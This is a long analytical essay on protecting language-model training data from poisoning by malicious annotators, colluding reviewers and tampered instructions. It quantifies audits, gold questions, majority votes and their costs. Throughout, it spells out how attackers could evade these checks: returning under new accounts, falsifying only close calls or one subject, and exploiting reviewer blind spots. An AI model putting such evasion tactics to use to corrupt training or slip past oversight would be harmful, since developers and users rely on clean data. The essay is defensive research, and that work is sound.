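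When an audit catches a worker, the developer must also decide what to do with that worker's earlier work. Wong's *An Authentication Protocol in Web-computing* gives two options, which are to discard all of it, wasting good results, or to audit all of it, which can take a lot of effort. For comparisons, the developer can usually discard it all, since the 13 attackers account for only 1.3% of the dataset. This requires a record of who labeled what, and the developer must keep the data out of training until the audit is finished. If a model has already trained on the poisoned items, deleting them from the dataset does not remove their effect, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

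### Attackers who return under a new name

Spot-checking depends on keeping banned workers out. Wong points out that a banned worker can return under a new identity and keep the error rate high. Some of the spammers Scale AI removed reportedly came back.

Sarmenta gives a separate bound for a saboteur who completes only l items under each name, then leaves and rejoins:

leak rate ≤ f / (ql), approximately

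If attackers in the running example stay for 50 items at a time, the bound is 0.8%, or 800 poisoned items. If they stay for only 20, the bound rises to 2%, which is no better than with no audit.

These bounds are loose, but direct calculation also shows that re-entry does considerable damage. An attacker who can easily replace an account has no reason to falsify only a fifth of their work, so suppose each attacker spreads their 100 labels over ten accounts and falsifies every label. A ten-item account survives a perfect 5% audit 60% of the time, so about 1,200 poisoned items get through, roughly eight times as many as when bans last.

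Checking a fixed number of items per account removes most of this advantage. If auditors check five items from every account, even one with only ten, the attacker does best by falsifying one item per account. The audit misses half of these, leaving about 100 poisoned items. Checking a fixed number adds about 900 checks in the running example, and would add many more on a platform where honest people often leave after a few items. Identity checks also make re-entry harder.

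### When annotators recognize gold questions

A gold question that an attacker doesn't recognize is as good at catching false work as an audit check that never misses. An attacker who falsifies a random tenth of their work will get at least one of five gold questions wrong 41% of the time, which is almost exactly how often five perfect audit checks would catch them. But attackers have several ways to tell gold questions from the rest.

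Repetition can reveal which questions are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of gold questions is small, workers see the same ones repeatedly and flag them. Attackers who compare the questions they receive can find them even faster. Suppose the developer has 50 gold questions and gives each annotator five at random. Any gold question one attacker receives has an 86% chance of also reaching at least one of the other 19 attackers. If ordinary comparisons get only one label each, an item that two attackers receive must be a gold question, so they can both answer it honestly. With a pool of 1,000, the chance falls to 9%, but the developer then needs 1,000 items with settled answers.

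An attacker may not need to recognize gold questions to pass them. Someone who falsifies comparisons about only one product or one kind of harm will answer every gold question on other subjects correctly. To catch this attacker, the developer would have to include gold questions on the targeted subject without knowing what it is.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose that a gold question for preference data should have an answer that almost nobody would dispute and should look like the ordinary items. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold questions and warn that too few leave the system open to attack. To find candidates, they rank comparisons by how confident a reward model is about which answer people prefer, and suggest that human experts then filter the top of the list. For the 10% of comparisons the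 reward model was most confident about, it matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of six public datasets.

They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some received gold questions selected this way, and others received questions with an explicit instruction, such as to choose the first option. The researchers compared annotators who got every test question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on ordinary items differed more when the test used the realistic gold questions. This suggests that realistic gold questions are better at finding careless workers, but the experiment did not include anyone trying to sabotage the data.

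The two criteria also conflict, because the most clear-cut comparisons are not typical. An attacker can pass by answering all the obvious ones honestly and falsifying only the close calls. Attackers with a similar reward model could even use it to rank the items and see which are likely to be gold questions.

Written answers are also harder to audit. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) observe in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that gold questions make little sense for tasks such as translating a paragraph, where many different answers are equally good. The same applies to demonstrations. A developer can score the quality of an annotator's text on a known prompt, but a good score does not show that their other texts are free of triggers.

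### How many checks it takes to judge someone's preferences

An auditor's disagreement means very little when a comparison has no settled answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how many checks it takes to identify a careless annotator in this situation. In their model, an annotator gives full attention to a fraction η of the comparisons, picking each answer as often as the wider population would, and flips a coin on the rest. The auditor has to distinguish a low η, such as 0.8, from a high one.

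The auditor can make two errors, passing a careless annotator or failing a careful one. Liu and colleagues proved that no test can bring the sum of their probabilities below

½ × exp(−D × number of checks)

where D measures how different the two annotators' labels look on an average comparison. If people are evenly divided on most comparisons, careful labels look almost like coin flips and D is tiny. On three of the four real datasets they examined, it would take between 100 and 500 checks to bring this lower limit down to a reasonable level. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. These are optimistic figures, because they allow the test to use the exact share of people who prefer each answer, which no real auditor knows.

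Liu and colleagues consider auditing on this scale infeasible for an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week. They add that a company able to pay for it could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, and would then need a way to assess the experts. In the running example, each annotator labels only 100 comparisons, so an auditor could check them all and still be unable to decide whether the annotator is malicious.

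A real auditor, who has only their own opinion to compare with, needs even more checks. In the model, the auditor and annotator agree with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly and consistently the two lean toward the same answers. Suppose that on every comparison, three-quarters of people prefer the same answer, and the auditor is typical of the population. Then c is 0.25. A fully attentive annotator (η = 1) agrees with the auditor 62.5% of the time, and someone who flips a coin on a fifth of the comparisons (η = 0.8) agrees 60% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other takes about 4,100 checks.

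Liu and colleagues do not assume bad intentions, but their formula extends to an attacker who flips labels at random. Flipping an honest label lowers expected agreement twice as much as guessing, so an attacker who flips a tenth of their labels has the same agreement rate as an honest annotator who guesses on a fifth. Identifying an attacker who flips a quarter would still take about 670 checks. Audits are therefore poorly suited to finding sabotaged labels that could pass for honest opinions.

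Liu and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which annotators label some comparisons twice without being told. This avoids differences of taste, because it compares each annotator only with themselves. If a fully attentive person gives two different labels with probability δ/2, the chance of matching labels is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

By the paper's estimates, the test needs fewer checks than an expert audit over a wide range of conditions, especially when people are evenly divided. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small, which may be too hopeful. If the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were paying full attention throughout, the 68% repeat rate would make δ 0.64.

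However, this test is almost useless against a deliberate attacker. Someone who always favors a certain product, or always marks the harmful answer as better, will give the same false label both times. They may even be more consistent than an honest annotator who finds the choice difficult.

### Bonuses for passing an audit

Audits can also determine what annotators earn. Liu and colleagues analyze this with a principal-agent model, the standard economic account of one party paying another whose effort it cannot see. The company announces a contract, and the annotator chooses the level of attention that best balances pay against effort. The annotator dislikes risk, and each additional bit of attention takes at least as much effort as the one before. The researchers measure how much the company loses because it cannot observe the annotator's attention directly.

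If everyone who passes receives the same fixed bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is now the number of checked items. If pay instead rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 with a fixed bonus and 4 with steadily rising pay.

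The fixed bonus does worse because annotators adjust to it. As the test becomes more precise, they can reduce their attention to just above the level needed to pass, with little risk of losing the bonus. In their gold-question paper, Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for a fixed bonus under a much broader class of tests.

Both papers assume that annotators care about money and effort. This assumption suits carelessness and cheating, but an attacker who wants to corrupt the model may gladly give up a bonus. Wong makes the same point about payment schemes in volunteer computing, where losing money is unlikely to deter a determined saboteur. Attackers do want to keep their accounts, so a passing mark may restrain them somewhat, but they can also use it to work out how many labels they can corrupt without failing. Under the agreement formula, a standard that tolerates guessing on a fifth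 of the comparisons also tolerates flipping a tenth of them.

Strict penalties can help an attacker. Wong discusses a scheme in which workers complete some computations as a deposit, and the system later bans everyone in a group whose results disagree. A saboteur can complete the deposit and then submit false results to get honest workers banned. A labeling platform that dismissed annotators for disagreeing with each other would have the same weakness.

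### Finding the honest group with a few trusted ratings

The methods described so far judge workers one at a time. Steinhardt and colleagues instead look for a large group of workers whose ratings are consistent with each other, then use a small number of the developer's own ratings to check whether that group is honest. In theory, this works even when most workers are malicious.

In one model of the problem, workers rate the quality of items that other people produced, such as written answers, and the aim is to select the best fraction β of the items. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning they make independent errors and, on average, rank items in roughly the same order as the developer would. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

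The method first assigns items to raters at random. Two raters seldom rate the same items, so comparing them in pairs reveals little. Instead, the algorithm uses a hypothetical complete table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the item is among that rater's favorites and 0 otherwise. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so their rows should be nearly identical. A table with many identical rows has low rank, which means that a few patterns are enough to describe it, so the algorithm can estimate missing entries from the rest.

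The algorithm looks for such a table, M, by solving an optimization problem. If A(i, j) is the rating that rater i gave item j, or 0 if there is none, it chooses M to

maximize the sum of A(i, j) × M(i, j) over all raters and items

subject to these conditions:

- Every entry of M lies between 0 and 1.
- Each row adds up to no more than β times the number of items.
- The nuclear norm of M is no more than (2 / (αε)) × √(αβ × raters × items).

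The nuclear norm is the sum of a table's singular values, which measure how strongly each underlying pattern is present. Limiting this sum favors tables with few patterns while keeping the problem solvable. The tolerance, ε, is how far the selected items may fall short of the best possible selection, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The limit on each row prevents a spammer from gaining influence by giving the highest rating to half of all items when honest raters give it to only a tenth.

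The developer then rates a small random sample of items and scores each row of M by how well it picks out the items the developer liked. The algorithm averages the highest-scoring rows, as many as there should be reliable raters, and turns the average into a final selection. In the basic version, where reliable ratings match the developer's on average, the selection falls short of the best one by no more than ε with 99% probability, provided that

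ratings per worker ≥ constant × 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the developer ≥ constant × log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

The developer needs its own ratings when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Attackers could then form a group with the same internal agreement and pattern of errors as the reliable raters, but with the items shuffled so that the group favors different ones. The raters' data alone would not show which group was honest, so the developer uses its own ratings to tell them apart. It makes these ratings after everyone else has finished so that attackers cannot adapt to them. The same check would help against a large group of annotators who all copied one chatbot.

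Neither requirement grows with the size of the project if the numbers of workers and items grow together, but both can be very large. If we ignore the unknown constants and assume a reliable share of 0.9, a target of the best half of the items and a tolerance of 0.1, the developer would need to provide about 620 ratings, which is manageable, but each worker would need to provide about 27,000. The figure for workers assumes as many items as workers. The general version of the theorem multiplies it by the number of items per worker, which is 100 in the running example, so each worker would have to supply 2.7 million ratings in a project that has only 100,000 items.

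A tolerance of 0.1 is also far too loose for this purpose. If every poisoned item had a quality of zero and every other item a quality of one, a tenth of the selected items could be poisoned. To limit the shortfall to 0.3%, the smallest dose that did harm in the poisoning experiments, the developer alone would need to provide about 1.5 million ratings. The theorem proves that a few trusted ratings can identify an honest minority, but the numbers of ratings it requires are impractical. The researchers think the number of ratings per worker could probably be reduced, but the number required from the developer is already close to the minimum when the reliable share is no larger than the share of items to be selected.

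*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) tested a related method on much smaller datasets. The method measures how often each pair of annotators agrees, uses those rates to divide the annotators into two groups, and identifies the honest group from one trusted annotator or by assuming that most annotators are honest. In a simulation with 60 annotators and 5,000 items, it detected colluders almost perfectly when they made up 30% of the annotators and answered correctly on every item they were not trying to corrupt.

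The method had more trouble when colluders imitated honest annotators' mistakes on the rest of their work. If they also corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in a single group and detected nobody. The attackers in the running example can do both, and they make up 2% of the workforce instead of 30%. The method would also have much less data to compare, because the average pair of annotators would share less than one item, even with three labels per comparison, whereas any two annotators in the simulation shared about 200.

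## When a reviewer is compromised

Senior review and audits both depend on the checker being honest. An attacker could bribe a reviewer, buy or steal a reviewer's account, or do good work long enough to earn a promotion to reviewer. Suppose the developer in the running example employs 50 reviewers, who each check 2,000 of the 100,000 items, and one of them works for the attackers. How much harm that reviewer can do depends mostly on whether reviewers can change items as well as approve them, and on who decides whose work each reviewer sees.

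### What a reviewer can do that an annotator cannot

A reviewer with the power to correct labels can falsify 2,000 items, while an annotator can falsify only their own 100. One malicious reviewer can therefore produce a leak rate of 2% even if every annotator is honest. Redundancy gives no protection if the review comes after the vote, because the reviewer can replace a label that three honest annotators agreed on.

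A reviewer can also remove legitimate items by rejecting them. If reviewers receive items at random, each can delete only about 2% of the examples on any subject, but if a specialty has only one qualified reviewer, that person can delete all of its examples.

Rejections also damage annotators' records. With random assignment, a reviewer sees about two items from each annotator and can lower anyone's approval rate by only two percentage points. A reviewer in charge of a fixed team of 20 sees everything the team submits and could get all 20 dismissed. If attackers' accounts replaced them, the malicious share would double to 4%, and the number of captured items at k = 3 would rise from 113 to 457.

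Strict banning rules let false accusations do more harm. Suppose the same 50 people also do a 5% audit, and the developer bans anyone with one bad item, as in Sarmenta's rule for volunteer computers. A dishonest auditor would check at least one item from about 94 honest annotators and could get them all banned. The developer can prevent this by having a different person do a follow-up check before any ban.

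A compromised reviewer could also tell attackers what auditors look for. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on training work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays the story, the people who audit these contractors are not allowed to explain why they suspect someone, because that would make AI use easier to hide. The signs they look for include repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Projects of that size need many reviewers, and any one of them could leak these signs.

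Whoever writes the gold answers or the instructions has the widest reach. Suppose one of the developer's 50 gold questions has a false answer, and each annotator gets five questions at random. About 98 honest annotators would receive the false one, and the software would mark them wrong for giving the correct label. Attackers who knew the false answer would pass. A false instruction would affect every annotator's work at once.

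### Waving work through, altering it and colluding

A reviewer who approves everything without reading it does little harm under random assignment, though the developer may never learn whether the reviewer was corrupt or just lazy. Attackers who falsify all their work submit 2,000 poisoned items, and about 40 of these go to that reviewer. If d is 0.5, an honest reviewer would have missed 20 of the 40 anyway, so the number of poisoned items in the dataset rises only from 1,000 to 1,020.

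A reviewer who alters work needs no accomplices, but leaves evidence if the platform stores the annotator's version beside the reviewer's. Changing all 2,000 items would be obvious, but changing a few hundred might not be. If honest annotators label 84% of items correctly, an honest reviewer who fixed every mistake would change 320 of the 2,000 labels. A dishonest reviewer can leave those mistakes alone and change 320 correct labels. The number of changes looks normal, and the dataset gains 320 poisoned items, slightly more than the smallest number that did harm in the poisoning experiments.

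A reviewer who colludes with annotators approves their false work but reviews everyone else's properly, and so can have an excellent record. If the platform assigns each item to a random reviewer, the colluder receives only about 40 of the attackers' 2,000 items. But if each reviewer has a fixed team of 20 annotators and the colluder's team is made up of the 20 attackers, all 2,000 items pass review.

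Fixed teams are dangerous mainly when reviewers recruit their own teams or annotators choose which team to join. If the platform assigns annotators to teams at random, then on average the colluder's team will contain 0.4 attackers and they will submit 40 items, the same number as with random pairing.

### Cases on record

No public report appears to document a reviewer in AI data work who took a bribe or colluded with annotators to pass falsified training data. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a colluder's approvals look like anyone else's and contractors who know of a case may be unable to talk about it. The contractors who spoke to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, did so anonymously because they were not allowed to speak to the press.

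The best-known failure of a reviewer tier, at Scale AI, involved too few reviewers, and nobody has accused those reviewers of taking bribes. But the former manager quoted by Landymore said that contributors went through no background checks and that nobody verified whether they had the degrees clients had asked for.

IBTimes Australia relays an interview with a contractor who had trained models for several firms and admitted to either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference.

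The trade in annotator accounts is the nearest thing to a colluding team. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on platforms such as Outlier. An account holder in a rich country lends their identity, someone in a poorer country works through a proxy that hides their location, and the two split the pay. One broker claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He also claimed to be a project lead at Outlier's sister company, Remotasks, but AlgorithmWatch considers this unlikely because Remotasks had already left his home country, Kenya.

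These people seem to have wanted money, and some were swindlers. One seller took $100 from the reporters and never delivered an account. Outlier responded that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and promptly investigates suspicious accounts. Even so, the trade in accounts weakens any defense that assumes two accounts belong to two people. A broker who acquired both a reviewer's account and annotators' accounts could approve their own work.

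Open-source software has a precedent for earning a promotion in order to abuse it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, for more than two years and became a maintainer with the power to publish new versions. In February 2024, this person added a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected computers. Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovered it the following month after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. The project's review had not stopped the backdoor because Jia Tan was by then one of the reviewers.

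### Random pairing, rotation and second opinions

Random pairing works best if the platform chooses the reviewer after the annotator submits the item. Attackers who know their reviewers in advance can choose to falsify only the 40 items their accomplice will review, so no honest reviewer sees the false labels.

Hiding annotators' and reviewers' names from each other also helps. A reviewer who can't tell whose work they are reading has to approve everyone's false items to protect a few people. However, attackers may be able to mark their work, for example by including an agreed phrase in a demonstration. Preference comparisons leave little room for such marks. In specialties where only some reviewers can judge an item, a developer can limit the probability that any particular annotator and reviewer are paired, much as Jecmen and colleagues did for conference papers. These measures don't restrain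 a reviewer who alters items, because that person can falsify the same 2,000 items no matter who submitted them.

If reviewers also train their annotators, the developer may prefer to keep teams stable and rotate the reviewers among them. Suppose reviewers move to a new team after each tenth of the work. A colluding reviewer whose team contains all 20 attackers then approves 200 of their items before moving on. Rotation can also expose the collusion. If the attackers keep falsifying everything, an honest successor with a detection rate of 0.5 would reject half their work, when none was rejected before. But the attackers can anticipate the change and work honestly from then on, leaving 200 poisoned items in the dataset. The developer can therefore have each new reviewer recheck a sample of the previous reviewer's approvals.

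The developer can restrain reviewers who alter items by requiring a second reviewer, chosen at random, to agree to every edit. With an honest accuracy of 0.84, reviewers who fixed every mistake would make about 16,000 edits, so the rule would add about 16% to the number of reviews. How well this works depends on what the second reviewer sees. If they read the edit and judge whether it looks reasonable, with a detection rate of 0.5, then 160 of the dishonest reviewer's 320 false edits pass. If they label the item afresh without seeing either label, and are right 84% of the time, only about 51 pass. Labeling afresh also blocks 16% of honest corrections, which lowers ordinary accuracy.

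Two dishonest reviewers gain little by cooperating under this rule. If both try to falsify everything in their queues, each will be the other's second reviewer on about 41 items, so their cooperation guarantees about 82 false edits. With five dishonest reviewers, or one person with five accounts, the number rises to about 816.

### Testing and auditing the reviewers

A developer can plant items with known errors in each reviewer's queue, as researchers have done with medical papers and computer code. Planting 20 per reviewer would take 1,000 items in total. A reviewer who approves everything will miss all 20, while an honest reviewer who catches only 30% of errors has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing them all. The results also let the developer estimate d, at least for errors like the planted ones.

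A colluding reviewer can pass this test by rejecting the planted errors, along with any other bad work from annotators they aren't colluding with. If reviewers can see annotators' names, the developer can plant errors under the names of real annotators. A reviewer who accepts these errors only under a few names has shown whom they are protecting. The developer must keep the planted errors out of the real annotators' records.

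To find a reviewer who alters good work, the developer has to plant correct items as well. A reviewer who randomly picks 320 of the roughly 1,680 correct labels in their queue to change would alter at least one of 20 planted correct items more than 98% of the time. As with gold questions, a reviewer who targets a single subject can still pass.

The people who write planted items and gold answers should not review work or manage those who do. This keeps reviewers from falsifying gold answers or giving them to accomplices, but it means the developer also has to trust the writers. A false gold answer is easy to notice when the question is clear. With 50 gold questions and five per annotator, about 100 people answer each one. At an honest accuracy of 0.84, about 84 should match a true gold answer, but only about 16 would match a false one. If honest annotators split evenly on a question, about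 as many would match a false answer as a true one, so this is also a reason not to use gold questions about contested matters.

An audit by the developer's own staff can catch all three kinds of dishonest reviewer, because the staff check the finished item and don't need to know how it went wrong. The limit of about 1/(qde) poisoned items per attacker applies to reviewers too. The developer must be able to undo everything a caught reviewer approved or changed. The table shows the limit on poisoned items for one dishonest reviewer with a queue of 2,000 items.

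| Checks per reviewer | Total checks | Poisoned items, d = 1 | Poisoned items, d = 0.5 | Poisoned items, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 147 | 294 | 490 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 37 | 74 | 123 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 7 | 15 | 25 |

Reviewers are easier to audit than annotators because each has a much longer record. In a 1% audit, the staff check one item from each annotator but twenty from each reviewer. At five minutes per check, the whole audit would take about 83 hours. The staff can also draw part of the sample from edits alone. If all of a reviewer's 320 edits are false, a perfect auditor will catch the reviewer on the first edit checked.

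### Who checks the last checker?

The developer's own staff could also be compromised. A skeptic might conclude that adding checkers only moves the problem, by the following argument:

1. A check is only as trustworthy as the person who makes it.
2. Any checker could be dishonest, so somebody else must check each of them.
3. A project has a limited number of people, so either the chain ends with someone nobody checks, or the checkers check each other in a circle.
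4. A person nobody checks, or a circle of colluders, can pass anything.
5. Therefore no system of checks can make the data trustworthy.

Every project has someone whom nobody checks, but that person's power can be small. An auditor who cannot edit items can conceal false work only among the items they draw. If a project divides items randomly among ten auditors and one is dishonest, the overall detection rate falls by a tenth. Only annotators and reviewers can put false work into the dataset, so an attacker would need to corrupt one of them as well as an auditor.

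The claim that a check is only as trustworthy as the person who makes it also fails when the developer combines many people's judgments. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011), a paper on abusive posts in online forums, studies raters who mark each post as good or bad. Each rater i is right with an unknown probability ψᵢ. The ratings alone can't show which posts are bad, because they would look the same if the good posts were really bad, the bad posts were really good, and each rater who seemed to be right 80% of the time were really right 20% of the time.

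Their method first divides the posts into two groups. For each pair of posts, it counts the raters who gave both the same rating and subtracts those who gave them different ones. Two good posts tend to have a positive result, as do two bad ones, while a good post and a bad one tend to have a negative result. If everyone rates everything, the expected result for posts s and t is

κ × q(s) × q(t), where κ = the sum of (2ψᵢ − 1)² over all raters

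Here q is +1 for a good post and −1 for a bad one. κ is the raters' total competence. A guesser adds 0 to it, and someone who is always right adds 1. The algorithm computes the top eigenvector of the table of results. This is a list of numbers, one per post, whose products match the pattern in the table as closely as possible. The algorithm then splits the posts into two groups by the sign of their numbers.

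At this point the algorithm still hasn't identified the good group. Ghosh and colleagues settle this with a single trusted rater, whose identity is known and who is right more than half the time. The good group is the one that agrees better with this person's ratings. By their bounds, a trusted rater who is right 75% of the time has to rate about 210 posts for 95% confidence, provided there are enough other competent raters. One who is right only 55% of the time has to rate about 5,300.

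This assumption is much weaker than requiring a last checker to be honest and right about every item. The trusted rater's special role is to answer one yes-or-no question, and their ratings otherwise count like everyone else's. Falsifying a few ratings would have almost no effect, but falsifying most of them could invert the whole result, which a developer would presumably notice. Steinhardt and colleagues' method also needed a few ratings from the developer to identify the honest group.

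The guarantee's other requirements are harder to meet in AI training. Honest raters must make independent errors, and every item must be objectively good or bad. Ghosh and colleagues restrict their model to unambiguous abuse, such as spam, which excludes much preference data. Colluders must also be few. With b colluders and n honest raters whose average competence is c, the bound allows for extra errors on up to 6b/(cn) of the items. For the 20 attackers and 980 honest annotators in the running example, this is 12% of items even if the honest annotators are never wrong, and 26% if they are right 84% of the time.

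Those are worst-case limits. In the paper's simulations, error rates fell to a few percent even when raters were not very competent on average. But the simulations included no colluders and averaged 15 ratings per item in one case and 50 in the other, compared with one to five in the running example.

Another version of the method weights each vote by the rater's record, which creates an opening for patient attackers. The ideal weight for someone who is right with probability ψ is

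½ × log(ψ / (1 − ψ))

An attacker who has built up a 95% record gets a weight of 1.47, while an honest annotator with a 75% record gets 0.55. On an item with three labels, the attacker outvotes two of these honest annotators, so an attack that needed two people under a simple majority now needs one. Ghosh and colleagues anticipate raters who behave well until the system trusts them and then falsify a single item. They prove that this attack has a very small chance of success as long as the colluders are few compared with the honest raters' total competence. That protection depends on having many competent people rate each item, which developers seldom pay for.

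### Instructions that outsiders can edit

Even honest annotators will produce false labels if somebody tampers with their instructions. In June 2025, Business Insider found Scale AI documents, including project manuals, that were open to anyone with a link. TechRepublic describes spreadsheets among them that labeled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others that named people the company had banned by mistake. Contractors said that outsiders could also edit some of these lists. TechRepublic mentions no case of sabotage, and Scale AI said it had disabled public sharing and begun an investigation.

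An outsider who could edit the list of cheaters could get honest annotators dismissed, as a corrupt reviewer can. An outsider who could edit the instructions would have more power than any reviewer. Suppose someone adds a line to the instructions that reverses the correct choice on a subject covering 1% of the comparisons. If everyone follows it, honest annotators will mislabel 1,000 items. Collecting three labels for each item won't help, because all three will agree. Reviewers will correct the annotators who ignored the new line, and auditors using the same instructions will approve the result. If someone updates the gold answers to match, those will be wrong too.

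The developer may be most likely to notice the change if an annotator reports that the new line seems strange and somebody reads the complaint. The developer can also restrict who may edit the guidelines, keep every earlier version, and require a second staff member to approve each change. Its own auditors can work from a separate copy of the guidelines that nobody on the labeling project can edit. If the two copies differ, the auditors' labels will differ from the annotators' on the affected subject, even though the annotators all agree with each other.

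## What each layer costs and how to combine them

Collecting three labels per comparison triples the labeling bill, while auditing 5% of everyone's work adds about 4% to it. In the running example, the two defenses leave similar amounts of poisoned data. But they rest on different assumptions, so an attacker who can defeat one may not be able to defeat the other.

### Cost and leakage in the running example

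Suppose one label costs 1 unit and one review or audit check costs r. In the table, r is 0.5 because the mathematics platform in circe's essay pays $25 an hour for reviewing and $50 an hour for writing. Costs are per comparison, so 1.00 is the cost of 100,000 labels in total. Every row assumes that 20 of the 1,000 annotators are attackers and that all reviewers and auditors are honest.

| Design | Cost | Poisoned items accepted | Fails if |
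|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no checks | 1.00 | 2,000 | anyone attacks |
| Three labels, majority vote | 3.00 | 113 | honest annotators often disagree, or attackers choose their items |
| Full review, d = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1,000 | attackers know what reviewers miss |
| 5% audit with bans, d = 1 | 1.04 | 143 | banned attackers return |
| 5% audit with bans, d = 0.5 | 1.04 | 291 | banned attackers return, or d is lower on the items they pick |
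| Full review and 5% audit, d = 0.5 for both | 1.54 | 145 | reviewers and auditors miss the same items |
| Three labels and 5% audit, d = 0.5 | 3.04 | 64 | honest annotators often disagree |

In the designs without audits, attackers falsify every item they label, because nothing discourages them. In the designs with one label and an audit, they falsify however many items get the most poison into the dataset, which is 20 each at d = 1 and 40 each at d = 0.5. The cost includes replacing the 1,300 labels from the roughly 13 attackers the audit catches, but not the cost of mistakenly banning honest annotators.

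When the developer combines full review with an audit, the auditors sample annotators' work before reviewers correct it. The audit limits how much attackers dare to falsify, and the reviewers catch half of what they still falsify. But if reviewers and auditors share a blind spot covering half of all comparisons, and the attackers know where it is, each attacker can falsify the 50 items they hold there and all 1,000 falsified items will be accepted.

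Combining three labels with an audit is efficient in that each check tests three annotators, so 5,000 checks test every annotator about 15 times. Attackers who falsify items without coordinating would get fewer than one poisoned item through. The figure of 64 is for attackers who tell each other which comparisons they share and falsify only the 113 where they hold the majority.

Even so, the extra labels are poor value when audits work. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20%, with d still at 0.5 and one label per comparison, leaves about 70 poisoned items at a cost of 1.11. Extra labels are more useful when bans don't last, because a majority vote doesn't require a record of which annotators are trustworthy.

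The cost of a small audit depends little on r. The platform's hourly rates give an r of 0.5 only if checking a problem takes as long as writing one. An auditor judging a comparison has to read the same prompt and answers as the annotator, and may earn more, so r could be higher. If r is 2, full review costs 3.00, the same as three labels, but a 5% audit costs only 1.11.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

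In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At those prices, labeling the running example once would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Two more labels for every comparison would add $200,000 to $2 million, and the checks for a 5% audit would add $2,500 to $25,000.

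Annotators may receive little of this money. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. At that wage, $1 pays for four minutes of work if the vendor keeps none of it. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. A developer who pays for extra labels by allowing less time for each one will lower honest annotators' accuracy, which the vote depends on.

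Prices for expert demonstrations are harder to find. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume $100 for each expert-made item, so the 600 annotations used for one database-query model would cost about $60,000. They say their estimates could be off by a factor of ten. The $100 figure is at least plausible, since circe mentions an advertised rate of $80 an hour for people with doctorates. At that price, 100,000 demonstrations would cost $10 million. With r at 0.5, full review would add $5 million, and the checks for a 5% audit would add $250,000. Review and audits are the main choices for written answers, because voting on labels is not an option.

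Lambert says a comparison by an AI model costs less than $0.01, so a developer could have a model judge all 100,000 comparisons for under $1,000. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. This suggests using the model to decide where to buy more human labels. Suppose honest annotators always agree, and the model agrees with them on 80% of comparisons. It would then disagree with about 19,600 honest labels and 1,600 of the 2,000 false ones. Buying two more human labels for each of these comparisons would add 42% more labels and leave about 470 poisoned items, which is much better than full review at d = 0.5. However, attackers with access to the same model can choose to falsify only the comparisons it gets wrong, and then it will agree with all their false labels.

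### Delay, redone work and lost annotators

The table leaves out some losses because they depend on timing. Preference labels are most useful when they compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so labels that arrive too late to fit into training lose value as the model changes. Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth batch.

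This schedule leaves little time to build a record on each annotator. If an attacker spreads 20 false labels evenly over six weeks, a perfect 5% audit has a 50% chance of catching the attacker by the end of week four and a 64% chance by the end of the contract. The audit would therefore catch about three of the 20 attackers only in the last two weeks, when the developer may already have trained on their earlier labels. Auditing more heavily at the start would help, and it fits with Lambert's expectation that teams will discard more of the early batches anyway. But an attacker can work honestly until the heavy auditing stops.

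Lambert points out that separating the people who write prompts from those who judge answers makes long conversations impractical, because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue. A developer who separates them to block trigger attacks may have to either settle for single questions or let the prompt writer choose how the conversation continues while other people supply the training labels.

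Bad work is harder to replace when experts are scarce. Lambert notes that developers must book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. If an audit exposes a mathematician as malicious in week five, the developer may not find anyone to redo that person's 100 demonstrations before the contract ends, and so lose them.

Wrongful bans can cost more than the attackers do. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, banning annotators after one bad item means replacing about 4,800 labels from honest annotators. Checking 20 more items from each suspect before any ban costs about 610 units at r = 0.5 and saves nearly all of those labels.

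The annotators lose more than the developer does. circe's friend lost his account after the platform sent him a message saying it could not give details of the violation. The essay doesn't establish whether he had broken a rule. An honest annotator who gets no explanation has little to appeal against, and without appeals the platform will have trouble finding out how often it is wrong.

### More labels per item or more items

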